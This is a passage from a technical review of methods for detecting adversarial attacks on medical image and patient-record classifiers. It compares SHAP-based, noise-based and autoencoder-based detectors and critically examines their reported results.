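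*A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models* also points out that SHAP needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. It is unclear what a "missing" pixel should look like, and the choice of baseline can change the scores. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) measured how much each nodule contributed to a model's prediction of lung cancer risk by removing the nodule from the CT scan. Simple ways of filling the gap often produced unrealistic scans and inconsistent attributions. The researchers' own method, which keeps the altered scans realistic, gave stable attributions.

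GradientSHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks. It uses gradients, the slopes that show how quickly the prediction changes as each pixel changes:

1. Pick a baseline at random from a set of reference images.
2. Pick a random point on the straight line between the baseline and the input. (Some versions also add a little noise.)
3. Compute the slope for every pixel at that point, and multiply each slope by the difference between the input pixel and the baseline pixel.
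4. Repeat with new random choices and average the results.

Each repetition takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many pixels there are. In the pneumonia example, if a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), the estimate can be written as 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab. The slope for A is 0.4 + 0.2b. Between "neither" and "both", b rises from 0 to 1, so the slope averages 0.5, which is A's Shapley value. The same calculation for B gives 0.3. The match is exact only because the example is so simple. For a real network, GradientSHAP gives Shapley values only if the pixels vary independently and the network is roughly linear between the baseline and the input, and neither condition strictly holds for images.

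Integrated gradients, a closely related method, uses one fixed baseline and evenly spaced points along the line from that baseline to the input. Its scores add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline.

### Detectors trained on attacked images

Fidel and colleagues applied SHAP to the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer, rather than to pixels. SHAP gives each neuron one score per class, which measures how far the neuron pushed the prediction towards or away from that class. With 64 neurons and ten classes, every image has a "signature" of 640 numbers. A small neural network then learns to tell the signatures of clean images from those of adversarial ones.

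In one example, the researchers altered a photograph of a car so that the classifier labeled it "cat". The signatures of clean cars had five distinctive rows. The altered photograph's signature kept two of them and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. The researchers speculate that the two surviving rows represent robust features of cars.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained the CIFAR-10 detector on 19,463 clean images and 10,134 adversarial images made with a wide range of attacks. When the same attacks appeared in training and testing, the AUC was 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on MNIST. When they left one attack at a time out of training and tested the detector on it, the AUC was almost the same, at 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and 97.3% on MNIST.

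The first experiment fits the first meaning of "attack-agnostic" and the second fits the second. The second test was easier than it sounds because the researchers held out only one combination of attack and distance measure at a time, so a detector tested on PGD with one distance measure could have trained on PGD with another.

It is also unclear how much the explanations add to the deep features. For medical images, Ma and colleagues used the features of the second-to-last layer. The last layer takes a weighted sum of those features for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. In a weighted sum, a neuron's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Apart from the conversion into probabilities, a SHAP signature is therefore a rescaled copy of the deep features. Fidel and colleagues may have found another good way to read those features,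 rather than evidence that explanations carry a separate signal.

Yang and colleagues noticed that the leave-one-out scores of pixels are more spread out in adversarial images than in clean ones. They measured the spread with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The simplest version of their detector flags an image if this range is too large.

This version performs poorly on attacks that produce very confident wrong answers. Presumably, when an image is far from the boundary between classes, removing one pixel hardly changes the prediction, so all the scores are small. The researchers therefore also measured how removing each pixel changes the values of neurons in the middle layers. This takes no extra runs of the classifier, since each run already produces those values. The full detector, ML-LOO, combines the spreads from many neurons using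 logistic regression trained on 1,000 adversarial images and their 1,000 clean originals.

The results below are for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, with detection rates measured at a 5% false-positive rate. They include two attacks not covered earlier: JSMA, which changes only a few pixels, and the Boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients.

| Attack in the test | AUC, trained on the same attack | AUC, trained on Carlini-Wagner | Detection rate, trained on the same attack | Detection rate, trained on Carlini-Wagner |
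|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96% | 96% |
| Boundary | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99% | 97% |
| JSMA | 98.1% | 98.4% | 82% | 91% |
| PGD | 99.9% | 87.9% | 98% | 48% |
| FGSM | 99.7% | 79.6% | 99% | 14% |

When trained on Carlini-Wagner images, ML-LOO worked well on attacks that, like Carlini-Wagner, look for a small change just large enough to alter the prediction. It did much worse on PGD and FGSM, which change the image up to a fixed limit. A rival detector's figures suggest that the second test used PGD images of varying strength, which would account for part of the drop on PGD. ML-LOO scored 95.3% on such images when trained on them, so training on Carlini-Wagner instead probably lowered its score by about seven points. Varying strength does not explain the drop on FGSM. On that attack, the Mahalanobis detector found 22% of the images and ML-LOO found 14%, although Yang and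 colleagues write that ML-LOO detects significantly more than its rivals at low false-positive rates.

ML-LOO therefore fits the first meaning in one test and the second in the other, and its results in the two tests differ greatly for some attacks. It also did poorly at low false-positive rates in some tests. With a DenseNet classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its AUC against Carlini-Wagner was 95.8%, but it caught only 66% of the adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 7% at a rate of 1%.

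Explanation-based detectors could do better on scans than they have on photographs. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, a detector based partly on kernel density had an AUC of 61% to 83%, far below the near-perfect scores of kernel density on Ma and colleagues' medical images.

A more practical objection is that leave-one-out runs the classifier once for every pixel, which is about 1,000 runs for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 50,000 for a typical medical input. Removing larger patches would take fewer runs but give a coarser map. Yang and colleagues also tried the simple spread test with integrated gradients, which need far fewer runs. The test worked reasonably well, but not as well as with leave-one-out.

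### Detectors that learn from clean explanations

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, object that detectors using SHAP signatures need adversarial examples for training, which they say weakens detection of unknown attacks. Fidel and colleagues found almost no such weakness in their own test. Ko and Lim also object to calculating scores for every class, which takes a lot of computation and produces a long signature.

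Their detector uses an explanation that takes less computation, the slope of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel. They compute this map for every clean training image and group the maps by predicted class. For each class, they train an autoencoder that compresses a map from 784 values to 64 and then reconstructs it. If an attacker alters a 7 so that the classifier labels it a 3, the detector passes the image's map to the autoencoder for 3s. That autoencoder was trained only on maps of clean images classified as 3, so it should reconstruct the new map poorly. The detector flags the image if the reconstruction error is above the cut-off for that class.

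Ko and Lim tested this on MNIST with a perturbation size of 0.1, and counted only attacks that changed the classifier's answer. The average AUC was 95.8% for FGSM and 99.4% for both PGD and MIM. At half that perturbation size, it was still above 95% for FGSM and above 97% for the other two. They used the same autoencoders for all three attacks. Compared with published results for four earlier detectors, the method ranked first on PGD and second on FGSM.

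This is clean-only training, so the result fits the fourth meaning as long as Ko and Lim did not use attacks to choose settings such as the size of the autoencoder. But the test was easy, because the digits are small, simple and nearly uniform, the perturbation size of 0.1 is five times the limit that Finlayson and colleagues used on medical images, and FGSM, PGD and MIM are closely related attacks. Using one autoencoder per class could also be a problem in medicine, because a rare disease might provide only a few dozen clean maps to learn from.

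Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, combine explanations with a noise test like that of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska. Their detector works as follows:

1. Compute the classifier's class scores for the image, before their conversion into probabilities, and a map of integrated gradients.
2. Add random noise to the image and compute both again.
3. Add up the changes in the class scores (the prediction sensitivity) and the changes in the map (the attribution sensitivity).
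4. Compare each total with a cut-off learned from clean images, chosen to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

The paper gives two incompatible rules for the last step. In one place the detector rejects an image if either total fails its test, and in another it accepts an image if either total passes. The first rule would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. With each cut-off set to wrongly flag 5% of clean images, it could flag up to 10% of them.

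The cut-offs come from clean images, but Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise level by testing several on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, so PASA fits the third meaning. The best noise level varied from 0.5% of the brightness range for MNIST to 35% for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

Adversarial images reacted more strongly to noise than clean ones on MNIST, but less strongly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The researchers suggest that clean photographs lie close to the boundaries between classes, so noise easily disturbs them, while strong attacks move images far from any boundary. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska rely on the opposite pattern in medical scans, expecting noise to barely affect clean images. A hospital using PASA would need to know which pattern applied to its own classifier and noise level, and it might need adversarial examples to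 find out.

Bhusal and colleagues compared PASA with several other detectors, including MagNet, which uses autoencoders to rebuild the image itself, and the simple spread test from ML-LOO. The table gives the average AUC over 14 combinations of attack and attack strength.

| Data and classifier | PASA | MagNet | Spread test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% | 94% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 80% | 79% | 51% |
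| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 93% | 79% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81% | 77% | 65% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 87% | 34% | 45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 79% | 35% | 47% |

The spread test looks far worse in Bhusal and colleagues' paper than in Yang and colleagues' paper. This may be partly because Bhusal and colleagues ran it with integrated gradients instead of leave-one-out, and without the middle layers.

PASA's averages also hide large differences between attacks. On ImageNet with ResNet and a perturbation size of 8/255, its AUC was 97% for PGD, 65% for FGSM and 37% for BIM, which is worse than guessing. The gap between PGD and BIM is surprising because the two attacks are so similar. At a perturbation size of 64/255, the AUC for FGSM rose to 95%. Even 8/255, the smallest size in these tests, is eight times what Ma and colleagues needed to fool their medical classifiers. On CIFAR-10, PASA's AUC was only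 59% against a version of PGD that limits the Euclidean distance and made much smaller changes. The researchers explain that integrated gradients may not register such subtle changes.

For a single-layer network, Bhusal and colleagues derive that the change in the attribution map is proportional to the change in the prediction, so the map would add almost nothing to the noise test. Their experiments with deeper networks are more encouraging. On ImageNet, combining the changes in the prediction and the map clearly beat using either measure alone. On CIFAR-10, one measure alone could do nearly as well as both, and which one worked better depended on the network.

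PASA also did well at finding disguised attacks in tables of numbers describing network traffic, with an AUC of 97% to 99%, compared with 63% to 76% for the spread test. Such tables are closer to vital signs than photographs are, but the researchers warn that some of the altered records might be impossible in real traffic.

PASA requires much less computation than leave-one-out, which partly answers the objection about computation. It took an average of 0.016 seconds per image, while MagNet took 0.0007 seconds once trained. Either would be fast enough for a radiology department.

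### How steady attributions are on medical images

A detector only needs explanations to differ between clean and adversarial images, though doctors may also want them to be correct. Disagreement between two attribution methods therefore matters little, as long as the detector always uses the same one. A bigger problem is explanations of clean images that change for harmless reasons, such as a different radiation dose, because the hospital would then either get false alarms or have to set a looser cut-off, which would miss more attacks.

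Yang and colleagues partly answer this objection. They note that explanations are sensitive to small changes in the input, but less so when the classifier has been adversarially trained. This suggests that the sensitivity comes from the classifier rather than the attribution method. If so, it is a useful signal of where the classifier is easy to fool, though clean images near a class boundary might still look suspicious.

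In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration tested two explanation methods that produce heatmaps, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. The heatmaps changed noticeably with the radiation dose and the rotation of the image, while the model's accuracy stayed stable. One of their examples was a large rotation of 50 degrees, but differences in dose are routine. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of explanation methods in medical imaging, found that the maps from two methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, changed by more than 40% under minor perturbations.

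Retraining the classifier can also change its explanations. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, then trained them further. They compared the heatmaps before and after on 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly both times. Their main measure was overlap, the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in at least one.

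| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The model with the steadiest explanations was InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that researchers cannot call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. For a detector, an update to the classifier could also move the explanations of clean images outside the range the detector has learned, even if the diagnoses stay the same. The hospital would then have to rebuild the detector, or at least reset its cut-off, after each update.

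These studies are only indirect evidence about the four detectors, because none of the detectors uses the attribution methods the studies tested. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* is a closer match, since its design includes integrated gradients. It compares the explanation of each skin image with the explanations of six harmless variants: brighter, higher in contrast, different in gamma (the balance of dark and light tones), slightly blurred, compressed, and reduced to half resolution and enlarged again. These variants would also make a good false-alarm test for PASA. Bhusal and colleagues measured false alarms on new clean images, but these came from the same collections as the images used to set the cut-offs.

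*Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution maps tend to highlight whatever stands out visually, whether or not it informs the prediction. Brain lesions, for example, often stand out against the surrounding tissue on MRI scans. If the map highlights a lesion only because it is conspicuous, an invisible attack might leave the map almost unchanged, and the detector would miss it. The results on digits and photographs suggest that attacks usually change the maps, but attacks on a scan with one bright lesion could be harder to detect.

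An attacker can also alter an explanation separately from the prediction, but Bhusal and colleagues argue that it is hard to restore the clean image's explanation while keeping the prediction wrong.

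## The SHAP detector tested on chest X-rays and patient records

Watson and Al Moubayed tested explanation-based detection on chest X-rays and electronic health records. They expected SHAP values to reveal an attack because the classifier would give extra weight to the parts of the input the attack had changed.

### The classifiers and the attacks

The X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 images from a Boston hospital, and the classifier was a DenseNet-121 for detecting cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The labels came from CheXpert, a program that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. This kind of automatic labelling was right about cardiomegaly on 95% of 687 X-rays that a radiologist had labelled. Watson and Al Moubayed counted uncertain mentions as positive and dropped every X-ray whose report did not mention the condition. The classifier was right on 82%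 of clean images, which is modest because only 29% of the images had the cardiomegaly label and always predicting "no" would be right on 71%.

The patient records came from two datasets. MIMIC-III covers about 53,000 adult admissions to intensive care at the same hospital, with an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per admission. Henan-Renmin covers 110,300 patients, with 62 features each from basic examinations and tests. The researchers trained RETAIN on both datasets. This network reads a patient's visits from latest to earliest and learns which visits and entries matter most. It predicted death with 81% accuracy on MIMIC-III and hypertension with 73% accuracy on Henan-Renmin.

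The researchers attacked the X-rays with PGD and with the version of Carlini-Wagner that minimises the Euclidean distance. PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, because it kept changing each image until the classifier got it wrong. They attacked the records with LAVA, which cut accuracy to 43% on MIMIC-III and 44% on Henan-Renmin. More than 40% of the attacked records were still classified correctly, and the researchers do not mention removing these records before testing the detectors.

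### The four detectors

All four detectors take SHAP values estimated with GradientSHAP as input. Two of them, SHAP-MLP and SHAP-Conv, are trained on both clean and attacked examples. SHAP-MLP is a small network with one hidden layer. SHAP-Conv is a convolutional network that treats the SHAP values as an image, so it works only on the X-rays.

The other two, SHAP-AE and SHAP-VAE, are autoencoders trained only on the SHAP values of clean inputs. SHAP-VAE is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input to a bell curve instead of a single point, and training penalizes curves that stray far from a standard one. For both, a support vector machine (SVM) then uses the reconstruction error to classify the input as clean or adversarial.

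On the patient records, SHAP-AE worked best when it compressed each input to 20 numbers, and SHAP-VAE when it compressed each to five. The layer sizes of SHAP-Conv imply X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, or about 150,000 SHAP values per image. If the researchers kept the same settings for the X-rays, SHAP-VAE compressed all of those values to five numbers. It could then rebuild little more than a typical SHAP map, so the detector would mostly measure how far a map departs from the typical one. That could be enough to detect attacks, because in the researchers' example images the important pixels clustered in the chest area before an attack and were scattered across the picture afterwards.

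### What each detector achieved

The researchers used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. They also ran two earlier detectors, kernel density and ML-LOO, for comparison. In the table, each arrow points from the attack used in training to the attack used in testing, and CW stands for Carlini-Wagner.

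| Detector | MIMIC-III, LAVA | Henan-Renmin, LAVA | X-rays, CW → CW | X-rays, PGD → PGD | X-rays, PGD → CW | X-rays, CW → PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-MLP | 77% | 81% | 100% | 99% | 58% | 46% |
| SHAP-Conv | – | – | 100% | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| SHAP-AE | 65% | 53% | 79% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| SHAP-VAE | 66% | 53% | 85% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Kernel density | 67% | 67% | 84% | 83% | 72% | 66% |
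| ML-LOO | – | – | 71% | 78% | 71% | 71% |

On X-rays, SHAP-MLP and SHAP-Conv were almost perfect against whichever attack they had trained on, PGD or Carlini-Wagner, but their accuracy fell to between 46% and 65% against the other. The two attacks disturb the SHAP values in different ways, so learning to recognise one helps little with the other. SHAP-VAE's accuracy stayed between 85% and 88% in all four X-ray tests. A hospital would therefore do better with SHAP-VAE unless it knew which attack to expect, in which case SHAP-Conv would be the better choice.

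The last two column headings may be swapped. Watson and Al Moubayed write that kernel density fell to 66% when Carlini-Wagner images were added to the test, but the table gives 72% for that case. They also write that SHAP-Conv generalised better after training on PGD and SHAP-MLP after training on Carlini-Wagner, but the table shows the opposite. All of these statements would match the table if the two headings were switched. The overall result would be the same, because each detector's range of scores on unseen attacks would not change.

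Accuracy also doesn't show how the errors divide between missed attacks and false alarms. On a balanced test, a detector with 88% accuracy could have caught 81% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, or caught every attack and wrongly flagged 24% of clean images.

The results on patient records are much weaker. The 77% accuracy on records that the researchers report in their abstract is SHAP-MLP's score on MIMIC-III, and SHAP-MLP was trained on LAVA examples. SHAP-VAE scored 66% on MIMIC-III and 53% on Henan-Renmin, which is barely better than guessing. Kernel density did better than SHAP-VAE on both datasets. LAVA was the only attack used on the records, so the experiment did not test whether any detector could generalise to a new attack on this kind of data.

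The researchers also claim an improvement of more than 10% over earlier detectors in all settings, but no single detector achieved this. SHAP-MLP did worse than kernel density on unseen attacks. SHAP-VAE beat kernel density by only one point on Carlini-Wagner images and five points on PGD images when kernel density had been trained on the same attack.

### Whether the autoencoders needed attacked examples

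An autoencoder produces only a reconstruction error, so the SVM has to learn which errors are suspicious. The researchers' descriptions of this step conflict. In both the preprint and the accepted manuscript of their conference paper, Watson and Al Moubayed train the SVM to classify errors as adversarial or genuine, which requires adversarial examples. Watson's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Machine Learning for Robust Modelling in Healthcare* (2023), gives the same account. But Watson and Al Moubayed's slides describe one-class SVMs, which learn the normal range from clean inputs alone. The slides contain the same results table, so at least one description must be wrong for those results.

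Details in the manuscript suggest that the SVM was the two-class version. The researchers compared it with logistic regression, which cannot learn from a single class. They also report setting the parameter C, which belongs to the standard two-class SVM, whereas the usual one-class version uses ν. The table is weaker evidence. A detector trained only on clean inputs would have no training attack, yet the table gives separate autoencoder results for training on PGD and on Carlini-Wagner. Those results differ by at most three points, which could be random variation between runs. Running the researchers' released code might settle the question.

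If the SVM did learn from two classes, SHAP-AE and SHAP-VAE fit the third meaning of "attack-agnostic", because the autoencoder learns from clean inputs but the decision rule depends on adversarial ones. The last two X-ray columns still test the detectors on an unseen attack, because it differs from the one used to fit the decision rule. SHAP-VAE's accuracy hardly changed, so a rule based on either attack seems to work for the other. A hospital would still need some adversarial examples to build the detector.

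With a one-class SVM, the detector could fit the fourth meaning, in which clean inputs determine everything, but only if the autoencoder's size and the other settings were also chosen without looking at attacks. The researchers chose them by a cross-validated search for the best results, presumably the best accuracy at separating clean inputs from attacked ones.

The SVM could have learned the pattern of a particular attack if it received a separate error for every pixel, but little more than a cut-off if it received one total error per input. The researchers set one of its parameters to 1 divided by the number of features, which suggests separate errors, since with only one error the value would always be 1. However, the steady results across the two attacks suggest that the SVM did not rely much on attack-specific patterns.

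Tuning a detector on attacks can inflate its results much more than it seems to have done here. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) re-examined AmI, an explanation-based detector for face recognition. AmI strengthens the neurons associated with features such as the eyes and nose, weakens the others, and flags a face if the prediction changes. With one setting at its default value, AmI caught 19% to 66% of adversarial faces, depending on the attack. Ma and Ye could reproduce the original results of 85% to 98% only by tuning that setting to the attack.

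The original evaluation of AmI included no clean faces, so it could not measure false alarms. When Ma and Ye set AmI to catch every successful Carlini-Wagner attack in their test, it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that had not fooled the classifier.

### Why patient records were harder

Watson and Al Moubayed attribute the weak results on patient records to the data and to how LAVA works. LAVA gives each entry in a record a saliency score, which measures how prominent the entry is, and changes the most salient entries less because a doctor is more likely to notice a change there. The researchers argue that this also changes the SHAP values less. LAVA may therefore partly evade an explanation-based detector, even though its inventors designed it to evade doctors.

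This cannot be the whole explanation, because SHAP-MLP scored 77% and 81% on the same records. LAVA must have left some trace in the SHAP values that the autoencoders missed. Perhaps they missed it because reconstruction error combines the differences across all features, so normal variation between patients hides the few small changes that indicate an attack.

The researchers also mention that records are sparse, change over time and have many dimensions. The number of dimensions alone does not explain the pattern, since both autoencoders did worse on Henan-Renmin, which has 62 features, than on the far more detailed MIMIC-III. The failed attacks may also be a cause, because a change too weak to alter the prediction may leave the explanation almost the same, and the test apparently counted such records as adversarial.

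### More errors on patients with enlarged hearts

Among the X-rays that the autoencoder-based detectors misjudged, 40% had the cardiomegaly label, compared with 29% in the whole dataset. Watson and Al Moubayed found no such difference for the other 13 conditions that CheXpert labels. If the test set had the same proportion of cardiomegaly labels as the whole dataset, the detectors were about 1.6 times as likely to misjudge an X-ray with the label as one without it. At an overall accuracy of 88%, they would have misjudged about 17% of the X-rays with the label and 10% of those without it.

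The researchers describe these errors first as missed attacks and then as false alarms, meaning X-rays that the detector wrongly called adversarial, so it is unclear which they were. Missed attacks would make it easier for someone to hide an enlarged heart, while false alarms would send more patients with the condition for an unnecessary check.

The researchers blame the class imbalance. They argue that the classifier makes more mistakes on the rarer class and that the detector must flag those mistakes as well as the attacks. In their view, this is difficult because a misclassified clean X-ray has SHAP values close to those of other clean X-rays. But they had introduced the autoencoders to detect only deliberate changes, and such a detector should let misclassified clean images pass. A simpler possibility is that the autoencoders were trained on fewer examples of enlarged hearts and rebuilt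 the SHAP values for those X-rays less accurately, which would produce false alarms.

### Why kernel density did so much worse than before

Kernel density had an AUC of at least 99% on every kind of medical image in Ma and colleagues' tests, and they reported 100% for detectors facing an unfamiliar attack. On MIMIC-CXR its accuracy was 83% to 84% on familiar attacks and 66% to 72% on unfamiliar ones. The two experiments differed in several ways:

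| | Ma and colleagues | Watson and Al Moubayed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | AUC | Accuracy |
| X-ray task | Collapsed lung | Enlarged heart |
| Network | ResNet-50, 128 features | DenseNet-121, 1,024 features |
| Size of changes | At most 1/255 per pixel for most attacks | Not reported |
| PGD | Standard version with a fixed limit | Continued until the answer was wrong |
| Carlini-Wagner | Fixed limit, PGD-like steps | Smallest Euclidean distance |
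| Images under attack | Only those the classifier got right | No mention of removing the others |

The difference in measure explains part of the gap. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, accuracies of 84%, 72% and 66% correspond to AUCs of about 92%, 80% and 72%, all still well below 99%. These conversions are rough, and a badly placed cut-off could have lowered the accuracy further on unseen attacks.

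The attacks seem the most likely cause of the rest. If PGD stopped as soon as the classifier's answer was wrong, both attacks on MIMIC-CXR resembled DeepFool, which was the hardest for Uwimana and Senanayake's feature-based detectors to catch.

Clean images that the classifier gets wrong could also have lowered the score. Kernel density compares an image with training images of the predicted class, and a misclassified clean X-ray may not resemble them. The classifier was wrong on 18% of clean images. If kernel density flagged all of those and made no other mistakes, its accuracy would be 91% on a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

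The class imbalance in Ma and colleagues' X-rays may also have helped their detectors, which could have done well just by flagging every "pneumothorax" prediction. Cardiomegaly appears in 29% of the MIMIC-CXR images, so successful attacks on them would more often have changed predictions in both directions. But this shortcut does not explain the high scores on fundus images and skin photographs.

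The effect of the network is harder to judge. Watson and Al Moubayed searched for the best kernel bandwidth instead of relying on a default, and settled on 0.1, which is small. At that bandwidth, a training image at distance 0.5 would add only about one hundred-billionth to the sum in the kernel density formula. With 1,024 features, many clean images could lie too far apart for the density to be informative.

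Ma and colleagues used the same images in training and testing, which probably explains some of the gap on unfamiliar attacks. Their 100% is therefore a doubtful benchmark, and the lower figures on MIMIC-CXR may be closer to what kernel density achieves on new patients.

The comparison with ML-LOO is even less certain. It scored 71% to 78% here, far below its results on everyday photographs when trained and tested on the same attack. Watson and Al Moubayed call leave-one-out impractical for X-rays but don't explain how they ran it in their own test. If they used a coarser version, it could have performed worse.

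### Later tests of the idea

In the thesis, Watson repeats the 2021 results unchanged and concludes that explanations can make any classification pipeline robust to adversarial attacks. The 53% result on Henan-Renmin does not support such a broad claim.

In a later chapter, Watson trained the same type of network several times, changing only details such as the random seed or the order of the training data. The versions were about equally accurate, but a simple classifier could tell their SHAP values apart. The networks included a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR. These results add to Elangovan and Ting's evidence that retraining a classifier can change its explanations, which could disrupt a detector that relies on them.

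Other researchers have used similar detectors on different data. For example, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) trains an autoencoder on SHAP values to detect disguised attacks on networks of connected devices.

Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, tested a simpler SHAP detector on records of 83,978 intensive-care patients. Four tree-based classifiers predicted whether each patient would die, with 77% to 80% accuracy. For each predicted class, the detector stores the lowest and highest SHAP value of every feature, using only clean training records so that the ranges don't depend on any attack. It flags a new record if any SHAP value falls outside that feature's range for the predicted class.

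The researchers ran seven black-box attacks against each classifier and counted only attacks that succeeded. The detector flagged less than 7% of the adversarial records in 22 of the 28 combinations of attack and classifier, and its results across all 28 ranged from 0% to 29%. The same rule flagged between 22% and 100% of adversarial records in a dataset of Twitter users, so it can work on some tabular data. This experiment used a different detector and different attacks, so it does not replicate the 2021 experiment, but in both, detectors built only from the SHAP values of clean data worked poorly on patient records.

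The rule itself may be part of the problem, because a single clean patient with an extreme SHAP value widens the range for everyone. It also checks each feature separately, so it misses unusual combinations, which an autoencoder could in principle detect.

Itzhakev and colleagues also tried detectors that use the records themselves instead of their explanations. An isolation forest flagged 95% to 97% of the intensive-care records altered by the Boundary attack, at a false-positive rate of 3% to 4%. The SHAP rule flagged 0.1% to 29%. Against HopSkipJump, a similar attack that usually makes smaller changes, the isolation forest flagged 20% to 30% and the SHAP rule 0.2% to 19%. The SHAP rule's wide ranges probably produce fewer false alarms, so the comparison is not quite even, but on these records the explanations were less useful for detection than the original values.

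## Detectors that need only the image and the prediction

The isolation forest that beat the SHAP rule on intensive-care records worked directly on the records, without explanations of the predictions. Several image detectors also work without explanations and, unlike the feature-based detectors, don't need access to the classifier's inner layers. A hospital could therefore add them to a commercial product that returns only a diagnosis and a probability. Some alter the image slightly and check whether the prediction changes. Others look for traces of tampering in the image, without using the classifier.

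### Why noise should disturb an adversarial prediction

In the weighted-sum example based on Goodfellow and colleagues, random noise barely changes the total. Faint noise should therefore leave both clean and adversarial predictions unchanged. An adversarial prediction stays wrong because the attacker's small changes remain in the input and the noise adds almost nothing to the total.

Noise can expose an attack only because real networks are nonlinear. Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *MedRDF*, argue that continued training bends the boundary between classes more sharply, which leaves small pockets of wrong predictions close to clean images. Adversarial images tend to lie in these pockets. Noise usually moves them out of the pocket and restores the correct prediction, whereas the prediction for a clean image usually doesn't change. Noise should make little difference if the attack moves the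 image deep into a large region of wrong predictions.

Noise can also change predictions on clean images. Xu, Zhang and Zhang added noise of strength 0.1 to chest X-rays with pixel values from 0 to 1. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 92.6% to 81.8%. The accuracy of AG-Sononet-16, a network designed for fetal ultrasound, fell from 93.4% to 28.2%, no better than guessing among the three possible diagnoses. The right amount of noise therefore depends on the classifier, even when the detector uses only the image and the prediction.

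### Squeezing the image and rebuilding it

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) simplifies the image with three "squeezers". The first rounds each pixel to fewer brightness levels, for example 32 instead of 256. The second, a median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The third, non-local smoothing, averages similar patches from different parts of the image. These should remove small adversarial changes while keeping the object recognisable.

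The score adds up the changes in the probabilities of all the classes:

score(x) = Σ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(squeezed x)|

If squeezing changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The maximum possible score is 2. The detector computes a score for each squeezer, keeps the largest, and compares it with a cut-off that no more than 5% of clean training images exceed.

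On handwritten digits, the detector caught 98% of successful attacks. On everyday photographs, the detection rate was 85% for CIFAR-10 and 86% for ImageNet, with false-positive rates of 4.9% and 8.3%. These averages hide large differences between attacks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Euclidean distance | 100% | 91.5–100% |

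Each figure comes from at most about 50 images. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of Carlini-Wagner, which raised the average. Xu, Evans and Qi suspect that their squeezers can undo the small changes made by Carlini-Wagner but not the larger ones made by FGSM and BIM. Feature-based detectors have almost the opposite weakness, since they performed worst on DeepFool.

The cut-offs also show that squeezing can change the predictions for clean images. On CIFAR-10, it changed some of them so much that the cut-off had to be 1.14, more than half the maximum score, while 0.0029 was enough for digits. The researchers set the cut-offs using clean images but chose the combination of squeezers by its results on attacked ones, so this detector fits the third meaning of "attack-agnostic".

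*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders trained on clean images. Meng and Chen had also considered adding random noise to the image, but dismissed this as naive because noise changes clean and adversarial images indiscriminately. One kind of detector flags an image if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly. Another compares the classifier's predictions for the image and its rebuilt version, which can reveal an attack even when the two look nearly the same. The detectors' cut-offs are set using clean images. If no detector flags the image, the classifier receives a rebuilt version of it. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that this step is meant to correct small changes that the detectors miss.

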